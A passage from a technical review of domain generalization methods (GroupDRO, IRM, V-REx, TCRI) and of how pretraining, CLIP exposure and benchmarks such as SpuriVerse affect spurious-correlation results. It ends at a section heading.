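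This objective doesn't remove the colour shortcut. In the worst training domain, the colour rule is wrong 20% of the time and the shape rule 25%, so GroupDRO selects the colour rule. The result is the same with cross-entropy loss, where the best GroupDRO solution puts all the weight on the 80% domain. In that domain, colour contributes log-odds of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ and shape 1.10. In any mixture of the two domains, colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time, so reweighting them cannot simulate a domain where the correlation is reversed.

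Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the difference between the domains instead. It splits the classifier into features $\Phi$ and a final layer $w$, and requires the same final layer to be the best one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\frac1S\sum_{d}R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

If the features contain only colour, the best final layer gives log-odds of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in the 90% domain and 1.39 in the 80% domain. No single final layer is best in both domains, so the constraint excludes colour. With shape alone, the best final layer gives log-odds of 1.10 in both domains.

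The constraint is too difficult to enforce exactly in a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. They multiply the classifier's output by a number $w$ and measure how much the loss in each domain would change if $w$ moved away from 1:

$$\frac1S\sum_d\left[R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, penalizes differences between the losses themselves:

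$$\frac1S\sum_d R_d(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_S(f)\big)$$

The table compares the classifier with the lowest average loss, which uses colour to predict the class whenever colour and shape disagree, with the best classifier that uses only shape. All values are calculated for ideal classifiers with cross-entropy loss.

| Quantity | Best average-loss classifier | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
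| Loss in the 90% domain | 0.286 | 0.562 |
| Loss in the 80% domain | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Average training loss | 0.354 | 0.562 |
| Worst training loss | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| IRM penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.0033 | 0 |
| V-REx variance, before multiplying by $\beta$ | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Loss in the reversed domain | 1.381 | 0.562 |

Both penalties are lower for the shape classifier, but these differences are tiny compared with the difference in average loss. Of these two classifiers, the shape classifier has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 62 or $\beta$ is above about 44. These thresholds could be different for classifiers that rely less on colour.

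The table also shows why V-REx is named after extrapolation. The loss of a fixed classifier changes linearly with colour agreement, and here it rises by 0.137 when agreement falls from 90% to 80%. The reversed domain is seven more 10-point steps away, so the loss there is $0.423+7\times0.137\approx1.38$. A small difference in loss between the training domains can therefore indicate a large loss after a reversal, and V-REx penalizes that difference.

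Target conditioned representation independence (TCRI), the method of Salaudeen and Koyejo, divides the features into a general part $\Phi_g$ and a domain-specific part $\Phi_s$. In the 2024 version of the method, Salaudeen and Koyejo minimize

$$\frac1S\sum_d\Big[R_d(\theta\circ\Phi_g)+R_d\big(\theta_d\circ(\Phi_g,\Phi_s)\big)+\beta\,D_d(\Phi_g,\Phi_s\mid Y)\Big]$$

The first term trains a classifier $\theta$ that all domains share. The second trains a separate classifier $\theta_d$ for each domain, and each of these classifiers can use both parts. The third penalizes statistical dependence between the two parts among images with the same label. The model uses only $\Phi_g$ and $\theta$ on new domains.

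One version of the penalty measures dependence by covariance. The other uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can also detect nonlinear dependence. For the $n_k$ images with label $k$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n_k^2}\operatorname{tr}(K_gHK_sH)$$

where $K_g$ and $K_s$ contain the similarity of every pair of images according to each part of the features, and $H$ subtracts averages. The result is large when images that look similar in one part also tend to look similar in the other.

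In ColoredMNIST, shape and colour are independent once the label is fixed, so the intended split has zero penalty. But the penalty is also zero if the two parts are swapped, or if $\Phi_g$ contains both features and $\Phi_s$ contains neither. The last case also minimises both loss terms, so the ordinary average-loss solution is among the minima of the 2024 objective as written. Salaudeen and Koyejo's proof excludes this case by assuming that both parts are correlated with the label. In the 2022 version, they also apply the IRM penalty to the general part, which discourages the use of colour there.

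### Results on the reversed digits

The table gives accuracy on the reversed domain in the 2022 experiments. For the first column of scores, Salaudeen and Koyejo chose TCRI networks by how independent each network's two parts were, and chose all other networks by validation on the training domains.

| Method | Chosen without test data | Chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 10.0% | 26.5% |
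| GroupDRO | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| IRM | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| V-REx | 10.0% | 49.7% |
| TCRI (covariance) | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| TCRI (HSIC) | 53.0% | 56.4% |

GroupDRO fails as the calculation predicts. IRM and V-REx instead fail in the first column because removing colour lowers validation accuracy, so the usual selection rule tends to pick networks trained with a weak penalty. Even with selection on test data, neither method does appreciably better than guessing.

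TCRI avoids the collapse without using test labels, but its accuracy of 51% to 53% is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 75% achievable using shape.

For the 2024 version, Salaudeen and Koyejo searched 25 combinations of settings with five restarts each. When they used test data for selection, worst-domain accuracy was 65.7% for TCRI, 62.0% for IRM and 59.4% for V-REx, so all three methods can find networks that use mostly shape. When they selected without test data, TCRI's worst-domain accuracy was 45.1%, with a standard error of 6.7 points, and the other methods reached only about 10%. The second loss term seems to matter, since removing it lowered TCRI's worst-domain accuracy to 27.7%.

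Salaudeen and Koyejo also tested the two parts of the features separately. With the 90% domain held out, the classifier specific to the 80% domain was right on 90.1% of the held-out images, and the one specific to the 10% domain on 9.8%. These are almost exactly the scores of rules that use only colour. The general classifier scored between 68.5% and 69.0% on all three domains, so the split worked well in this fold.

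The method worked less well when the reversed domain was held out. The general classifier then scored 65.6% and 63.4% on the training domains and 44.1% on the reversed one. Salaudeen and Koyejo conclude that the general part does not use colour, but the drop of about 20 points suggests that it kept some colour information.

A simpler simulation shows that TCRI can work when its assumptions hold. The data had one stable and one spurious feature in two domains. Average-loss training gave these features weights of 0.29 and 0.71, and IRM gave them 0.28 and 0.71. TCRI gave them 1.01 and 0.06, close to the ideal 1.04 and 0. Separating these two features is much easier than separating the features of a neural network.

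### Adding another training domain

The four-domain versions of ColoredMNIST test the explanation of GroupDRO's failure. The table shows accuracy on the 10% domain with a third training domain added to the 90% and 80% domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo selected all these networks using test data.

| Method | 70% domain added | 20% domain added |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| GroupDRO | 36.4% | 71.4% |
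| IRM | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| V-REx | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| TCRI (covariance) | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| TCRI (HSIC) | 49.9% | 65.4% |

With the 20% domain in its training data, GroupDRO can form a mixture in which colour agrees with the label half the time and so doesn't help predict it. The best classifier for that mixture uses only shape and scores 75%, close to the 71.4% measured for GroupDRO. The method works well here because the training data already link colour to the label in both directions. The same is true of the other three folds of this version, where it scored 69.7% to 72.0%.

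With the 70% domain, an ideal GroupDRO classifier should also follow shape, because colour contributes log-odds of only 0.85 in the worst training domain, 0.25 less than shape. The measured accuracy of 36.4% is far below the 75% that following shape would give. Shape's small advantage can easily disappear if the network recognizes digits imperfectly or has not fully shifted its weights to the worst domain. IRM scored higher, at 43.8%, but it scored only 49.0% to 54.2% on the other three folds, so its networks had apparently learned very little.

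### Art styles, photo sources and camera traps

The regrouped PACS and VLCS are harder for these objectives in that a network can reach almost zero loss in every training domain while relying on a spurious cue. In the hard folds of PACS, that cue is style for paintings and cartoons, and in VLCS it is photo source. When the loss is zero in every training domain, GroupDRO has no worst domain to improve and the IRM and V-REx penalties vanish, so none of the three objectives pushes the network to rely on objects instead.

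The table gives the 2022 scores without selection on test data. C stands for cartoons, A for art paintings, S for SUN09 and L for LabelMe. The first letter shows the source of the urban or animate images.

| Method | PACS: C/A | PACS: A/C | PACS: photos | VLCS: S/L | VLCS: L/S | VLCS: Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 31.2% | 42.8% | 97.6% | 37.9% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
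| GroupDRO | 37.7% | 42.1% | 95.7% | 37.6% | 50.9% | 84.2% |
| IRM | 30.3% | 39.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% | 46.2% | 68.6% |
| V-REx | 37.5% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 38.1% | 43.5% | 80.0% |
| TCRI (covariance) | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% | 50.4% | 55.7% |
| TCRI (HSIC) | 35.1% | 52.5% | 68.5% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 60.6% |

GroupDRO and V-REx improve the lowest PACS score by about 6 points, but it remains well below 50%. On VLCS, neither changes the lowest score by more than 0.3 points. IRM raises it by 3.4 points but lowers the Pascal VOC score by 14 points.

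The covariance version of TCRI has the highest minimum score on both datasets, but it could have reached most of its scores by giving every image the same label. When models were selected on test data, different methods again had almost identical scores, which strengthens this suspicion. On the second PACS domain, both versions of TCRI scored 62.3%, as did IB-IRM, a variant of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry. On the first VLCS domain, IRM and the covariance version of TCRI both scored 49.6% with the same standard error, and always answering "inanimate" would score 49.7%.

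The 2024 figures for PACS add little to those from 2022. Salaudeen and Koyejo report an average accuracy of 63.4% and a minimum of 62.3% for the HSIC version in 2024. The 2022 paper has the same results for the covariance version and a minimum of 35.1% for the HSIC version, so the label is probably wrong in one of the two papers. The 2024 paper also lists two minimums for V-REx, 33.8% in the text and 37.5% in the table. The table's figure matches the one from 2022.

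The 2024 version adds results on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs. TCRI had a worst-domain accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 39.9% for GroupDRO, 38.1% for V-REx, 35.1% for average-loss training and 32.6% for IRM. TCRI's lead over GroupDRO is well within its standard error of 1.6 points.

TCRI's average accuracy was also higher than that of average-loss training, by 5 points, at 49.2%. Part of this lead may come from a weak baseline, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 47.2% with average-loss training after searching 20 settings instead of five. When Salaudeen and Koyejo selected models on test data, average-loss training had the higher average, 52.9% against 51.2%. They expect average-loss training to be enough on this dataset because they assume that the dataset's spurious features add nothing to a complete description of the animal.

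### The 2020 comparison on ordinary benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first DomainBed study had already made many researchers doubt that special training objectives help. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven benchmarks. The table shows four of the methods. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven benchmarks | Average, chosen on test data |
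|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.7% | 77.4% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.1% | 77.2% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 78.1% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 77.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

CORAL had the best average of the nine methods with ordinary selection, but beat average-loss training by only 0.2 points. GroupDRO and IRM lost 7.5 and 5.5 points on DomainNet, so aiming at the worst domain or at invariance can reduce accuracy. The study did not include V-REx or TCRI.

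The last column shows how much one dataset can influence such an average. IRM is 0.3 points ahead of average-loss training there, but it would be 1.8 points behind without ColoredMNIST, where it scored 70.2% against 58.5%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rule out better methods, and they noted that older methods might also improve with larger networks and more careful tuning. The study is six years old, and most of its benchmarks had no strong reversal. It is good evidence that these methods help little with ordinary style changes, but weaker evidence about their value when a shortcut reverses.

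### How many domains rule out a shortcut?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that IRM can keep spurious features unless the number of training domains exceeds the number of those features. For example, suppose the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and there are two spurious features, each a multiple of $Y$ plus noise of a fixed size. The multiples are 2 and 1 in the first training domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's link with the label differs between the domains, but the sum of the features is $3Y$ plus noise in both, so it will pass any stability test based on these domains. If both links reverse in a new domain, the sum becomes $-3Y$ plus noise.

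A third training domain with multiples of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum there is only $2Y$ plus noise. More generally, $S$ domains give $S-1$ independent comparisons, and each comparison can rule out one direction among the spurious features. Ruling out every combination of $m$ spurious features therefore requires $m+1$ sufficiently different domains.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives the same number for a model with normally distributed features. If $k$ of the $p$ feature dimensions are stable, its general condition requires at least $p-k+1$ domains. This condition is sufficient, but fewer domains can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simple, structured way. Salaudeen and Koyejo also cite later variants of IRM that need fewer domains because they compare more than one statistic.

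ColoredMNIST meets the condition because it has one spurious feature and two training domains, so a shortage of domains does not explain why IRM fails there. Each PACS fold has three training domains, enough for two comparisons, but the styles probably differ in many more than two ways.

The number of domains also matters less than how much they differ. In a special case of the 2026 model, where the domains change only the links between the spurious features and the label, the number of images needed per domain is proportional to

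$$\frac{k(p-k)}{S\,\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures the largest difference between domains. The formula assumes that the domains differ by a comparable amount in every spurious direction. Twice as many domains then halve the images needed per domain, whereas domains that differ twice as much reduce the number to a quarter. If $\gamma$ is zero, no amount of data is enough.

Experiments in the same paper support this conclusion. On Waterbirds, less biased training data raised worst-group accuracy from 68% to 84% with average-loss training, from 74% to 86% with IRM and from 79% to 87% with GroupDRO. Starting from average-loss training, changing the data helped more than switching to GroupDRO on the original data. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of diversity, because changing the data also weakened the spurious correlation.

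### When the data are sufficient but the search is too hard

The 2026 paper also proves that a practical algorithm may fail even with enough data. It constructs problems with a unique stable direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples, even with only two domains. To find that direction, any polynomial-time algorithm would also have to recover a hidden sparse pattern, which the proof assumes is hard. The result depends on this assumption and concerns specially constructed worst cases.

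In a simulation with 20 features, four of them stable, a computer can try all 4,845 ways to choose four features. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as this exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. However, the search quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

The paper lists several conditions that make the problem easier. One is that the spurious features' correlations with the label clearly vary between domains, while the stable features' correlations do not. It places ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds roughly in this category. The failures on ColoredMNIST are therefore more likely to come from model selection and imperfect training than from this computational barrier.

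### Learning from randomly drawn domains

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, avoid assumptions about causes and spurious features. They assume that training and test domains are independent random draws from the same population, and that some classifier has an error below a tolerable level $\tau$, with a margin $\alpha$ to spare, in every domain. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest error on its worst training domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains in which this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

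$$C\,\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training domains and $C$ is a constant. $D$, the domain shattering dimension, measures how freely the available classifiers can succeed in some domains and fail in others. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which, whatever subset one picks, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in that subset and above $\tau$ in the rest. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the number of domains must grow roughly in proportion to $D$.

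One example of how average-loss training can fail compares two classifiers. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. The second is always right in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Average-loss training picks the second, because its average error is only 25%. Training to minimize the worst domain's loss picks the first, because its error in its worst domain is 30% rather than 50%.

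GroupDRO's failure on ColoredMNIST is consistent with the theorem, which limits the share of domains with high error but not the size of that error. If one domain in ten reversed the correlation between colour and label, two randomly drawn training domains would include no reversed domain 81% of the time. In that case, the classifier would rely on colour and fail in about 10% of new domains. Once the training data include a reversed domain, the colour rule's worst training error rises to 90% and shape becomes the better choice. More training domains help GroupDRO mainly by making it more likely that at least one is reversed.

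Dwork and colleagues also describe work from 2019 in which Mohri and colleagues assume that every test domain is a mixture of the training domains. If that assumption holds, robust training over those mixtures is well justified. The assumption fails in the hard fold of ColoredMNIST, because writing the 10% domain as a combination of the 90% and 80% domains would require weights of $-7$ and $8$, and a mixture can't have negative weights.

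### Group labels and generated backgrounds

GroupDRO is much more effective with groups than with domains. In ColoredMNIST, the colour rule fails completely in two of the four groups, so minimizing the worst-group loss would lead the model to use shape even if no training domain reversed the colour correlation. But this requires a colour label for every training image.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, combine group labels with generated pictures. Their method works as follows:

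1. One model finds the labelled object in each training image, and a second traces its outline.
2. An image generator keeps the object and draws four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest".
3. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learns to give similar features to pictures of the same object on different backgrounds, and different features to pictures of other objects.
4. The network learns the labels for two passes through the data with equal weight on all groups, followed by four passes with GroupDRO.

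The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on versions of NICO++ and MetaShift, another collection of objects in different contexts. DFR retrains only the last layer of a network on validation data with groups of equal size. DaC combines objects and backgrounds from different training images.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
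| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | Validation | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The new method beats average-loss training by 12 to 22 points, but on Waterbirds and NICO++ it is only 0.1 points ahead of the best existing method, far less than the variation between runs. Its lead on MetaShift is larger, at 3.4 points, although the standard deviation there is 2.2 points.

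Generated backgrounds alone were not enough. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the third step and trained directly on the generated pictures with GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than the 91.6% they report for GroupDRO without generated pictures. Starting GroupDRO without the two passes of equal weighting lowered worst-group accuracy by about 4.8 points.

The method also depends on knowing where the shortcut is. Replacing the background breaks a link between birds and water. It would not change the brushstrokes on a painted dog or the outlines of a cartoon horse, so it would probably help less with the style shortcut in the regrouped PACS. Yadav and colleagues did not test a held-out style or a reversed domain.

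None of the methods in this section needs images from the test domain for training. GroupDRO over domains, IRM, V-REx and TCRI need only the domain of each training image, which is usually known. However, researchers sometimes use labelled test images to choose settings, as they did for most of the better scores on ColoredMNIST.

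## What pretraining and vision-language models change

A classifier that never trains on images from the test domain can still start from a network pretrained on many similar images. The usual ImageNet pretraining uses mainly photographs, but newer networks were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, including paintings, cartoons and sketches. Such a network may already recognize a horse in any style without using style as a shortcut. But a high score on a held-out style may then reflect earlier exposure to that style.

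### Pretraining does not undo a bias in the training data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, begin with a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If that loss has a minimum, training from starting weights $w_{\text{start}}$ ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{train}} + P_\perp\,w_{\text{start}}$$

The first term depends only on the training images. The second is the part of the starting weights that acts on directions absent from those images. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, which represent the object, the background and pencil texture, and the texture number is zero in every training photograph. The loss then doesn't depend on the texture weight, so training leaves that weight at its pretrained value, and a good value helps on sketches. The background weight ends up the same whatever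 the starting weights are.

ColoredMNIST is an example of the second kind because its training data contain every combination of shape and colour. A linear classifier trained on those two features would reach the same final weights whatever its initial weights, and its predictions would still follow colour.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested real networks on four altered versions of ImageNet. In two, the test images contained something new, either a random tint or an upside-down view. Pretrained networks were clearly more accurate on these images than the trend for networks trained from scratch would predict from their accuracy on the training distribution. In the other two, the test images contained nothing new. In one, a tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The advantage of pretraining was close to zero in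 both, even when the researchers varied the strength of the bias.

The theorem does not cover a shortcut that fits every training image, because the logistic loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and has no minimum. In the hard folds of the regrouped PACS, the test pictures also show combinations missing from training, such as non-urban paintings, so pretraining could in principle help, but accuracy still fell well below chance. On the one-to-one versions of Spawrious, where the breeds also appear against new backgrounds, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of pretrained network.

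Pretraining can reduce the number of images needed to replace a biased dataset. For the task of classifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited photographs of women to change blond hair to another colour, or another colour to blond. They kept both versions of each photograph, so only hair colour predicted the label. A pretrained network fine-tuned on 64 of these pictures had higher worst-group accuracy than expected from its average accuracy. The same network showed little such gain when fine-tuned on the full, biased dataset. Networks trained from scratch needed many more of the edited pictures to reach similar accuracy.

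### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

Yu and colleagues measured how much of a held-out score could come from pretraining alone. They fitted an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to the training domains in two ways, both minimizing the average loss. First they retrained only the last layer, so every feature still came from ImageNet, and then they retrained the whole network in a separate version.

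| Held-out domain | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS: art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS: cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS: sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS: Pascal VOC | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 58.1% | 66.3% |
| VLCS: Caltech-101 | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 71.4% | 71.7% |

On PACS photographs, retraining the whole network on paintings, cartoons and sketches gave no higher accuracy than training only the last layer. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, so the pretrained features already separated these classes and the last layer only had to learn which label went with each. A score of 97% on photographs therefore gives little information about how well a training method generalizes from art to photographs. On sketches, retraining the whole network gained 31 points, which must come from what it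 learned from the other three styles.

Yu and colleagues checked this explanation with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of two image sets' features. The distance from ImageNet was 128 for the paintings, 149 for the cartoons and 210 for the sketches, and the gains from full retraining increased in the same order. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, retraining only the last layer did better than full retraining in three domains and slightly worse in the fourth, clip art, which was the furthest from ImageNet. Resemblance to ImageNet cannot be the only factor, though, because full retraining also gained 8 points on LabelMe, which consists of photographs.

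Besides model selection, this is a second way information about the test domain can leak into a result. A method could rank higher by preserving ImageNet features better, without learning anything more general from the training domains. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend training from scratch or, where a benchmark is too small for that, self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels, for instance by giving two crops of one picture similar features.

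With ordinary pretraining, retraining only the last layer scored 67.9% on OfficeHome, and retraining the whole network scored 65.5%. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised pretraining method, the scores were 43.4% and 57.3%. Yu and colleagues take the change as a sign of less leakage. But self-supervised features may need more adjustment before one layer can separate the classes, in which case retraining the whole network would score higher even if the pretraining images resembled the test domain just as closely.

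Their new rankings of ten methods give some further support. The ranking with ordinary pretraining had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from scratch, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for two self-supervised networks. None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with ten methods. Some methods changed rank considerably. For example, Fishr, which encourages invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of the training run, came first every time. GroupDRO and IRM ranked below average-loss training with all three kinds of pretraining.

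### How much CLIP owes to pictures it has seen

Recent domain generalization methods usually start from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training brings each image's list close to its caption's. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

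CLIP does much better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this advantage depends on sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found little effect, but millions of other pictures in the same styles remained.

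They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to tell natural images from renditions, their term for drawings, paintings and similar pictures. They then used the classifiers to sort about 200 million web images and kept only those classified with confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models that they trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

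| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Some generalization remains, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes.

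Exposure to sketches is an advantage for someone who needs a sketch classifier. It becomes a problem when a researcher cites the score as evidence that the classifier would handle a style missing from the web data. These experiments also test unfamiliar styles, not reversed correlations.

### DomainBed split by what CLIP already knew

Exposure to similar pictures does not guarantee that a model learned to name them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, propose the alignment hypothesis instead: after fine-tuning, a model will do well on an image if and only if pretraining had already matched that image to its class name. They measure the match by the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers,

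$$s(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text parts of CLIP before fine-tuning, $I$ is the image and $T$ is a phrase containing its correct label. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images.

They used the score to divide five DomainBed datasets into an aligned part, with scores of at least 0.21, and a misaligned part, with lower scores. They chose 0.21 by eye, as the point where accuracy began to climb. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, including 12.4% of VLCS, because many had wrong labels. They also discarded images scoring above 0.40, because these often contained the class name in writing.

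All the fine-tuned models in the table trained on the complete training domains. CLIPood keeps the parameters and outputs close to those of the original CLIP. MIRO keeps the features close, and MPA averages the parameters during training. The last row shows a reference model that also trained on images from the test domain.

| Model | Five datasets: aligned | Five datasets: misaligned | PACS: aligned | PACS: misaligned | VLCS: aligned | VLCS: misaligned |
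|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 98.5% | 81.4% | 95.9% | 80.2% |
| Average-loss training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 87.1% | 76.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 98.1% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 87.2% | 92.5% | 80.7% |
| Reference model | 91.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 92.4% |

On the aligned part of PACS, CLIP performed well without further training. Fine-tuning it to minimize average loss lowered its accuracy there by 11 points, presumably because the network lost useful features while adapting to the training domains. The leading methods avoid most of that drop, which may explain much of their advantage.

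Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features instead of learning new ones. The low scores on misaligned images support this only in part. CLIPood scored 28 points lower on these images than on aligned ones, but the reference model also scored 15 points lower, so many of them are hard even for a model trained on the domain. In some the object is small, and some labels may still be wrong. CLIPood also improved on plain CLIP by 9.0 points on misaligned images and by 5.7 on aligned ones, where it had less room to improve, so it must have learned something from the training domains. It still trails the reference model by 19 points on misaligned images and 6 on aligned ones, and a single DomainBed average hides that difference.

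### A rising trend on the OODSelect images

Among ordinary classifiers, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the images chosen by OODSelect. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the comparison, without fine-tuning, on vision-language models, which connect images and text as CLIP does. The negative trend disappeared, and the weakest correlations between the two accuracies were 0.78 for PACS, 0.62 for VLCS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita and 0.94 for the chest X-rays.

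They do not interpret this as robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, so the supposedly in-distribution images may have been as unfamiliar to them as the selected ones. Or the models may have seen all the images during pretraining, since many of these datasets are public. Either way, the comparison would not be between familiar and unfamiliar images. The search also selected images that mislead classifiers trained on particular domains, and a model trained on web data may have quite different shortcuts.

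### SpuriVerse and the models of 2025

Finding those shortcuts is difficult because nobody can list every correlation in billions of web pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from mistakes. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They put 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images to GPT-4o, which got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o judged which errors might come from a spurious feature and named the feature. Human reviewers accepted 194 cases.
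3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without.
4. An image generator drew ten pictures from each description.
5. They kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten generated ones. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining although the sun is visible. The table gives results for six of the 15 models tested.

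| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best score on the original images, 37.9%, is below chance, but it is much weaker evidence of a reversed rule than the low scores on the regrouped PACS. GPT-4o had already got every original image wrong, so the selection explains its low score and also lowers the scores of models that make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, although the fifth step selected those too. A model that was right half the time on both sets of ten pictures would show a 30-point gap by luck in 13% of cases. Since 124 of the 194 cases passed,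 the gaps in most of those 124 are probably real.

The benchmark also does not show that such errors are common. The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes on the original questions, though the strict filter must have missed others.

Another problem with SpuriVerse is that option B is correct in more than 60% of its questions, according to *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025). Always answering "B" would therefore probably have beaten all 15 models. Ye, Li and colleagues shuffled the options and tested a system in which a language model, without seeing the picture, sends short factual questions to a vision model that refuses anything requiring interpretation. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the vision model, the system's accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 37.5% when Qwen answered directly and 47.4% when it reasoned step by step first.

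Yang and colleagues got a larger improvement by fine-tuning the same Qwen model on some kinds of spurious correlation and testing it on others. After training on generated pictures, its accuracy on the original images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. Some of the gain could come from the model learning to prefer option B. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16.1% to 41.9%.

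All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have since replaced them, so the scores are not an estimate of how the best multimodal models perform at the end of 2026.

### Tests from 2026

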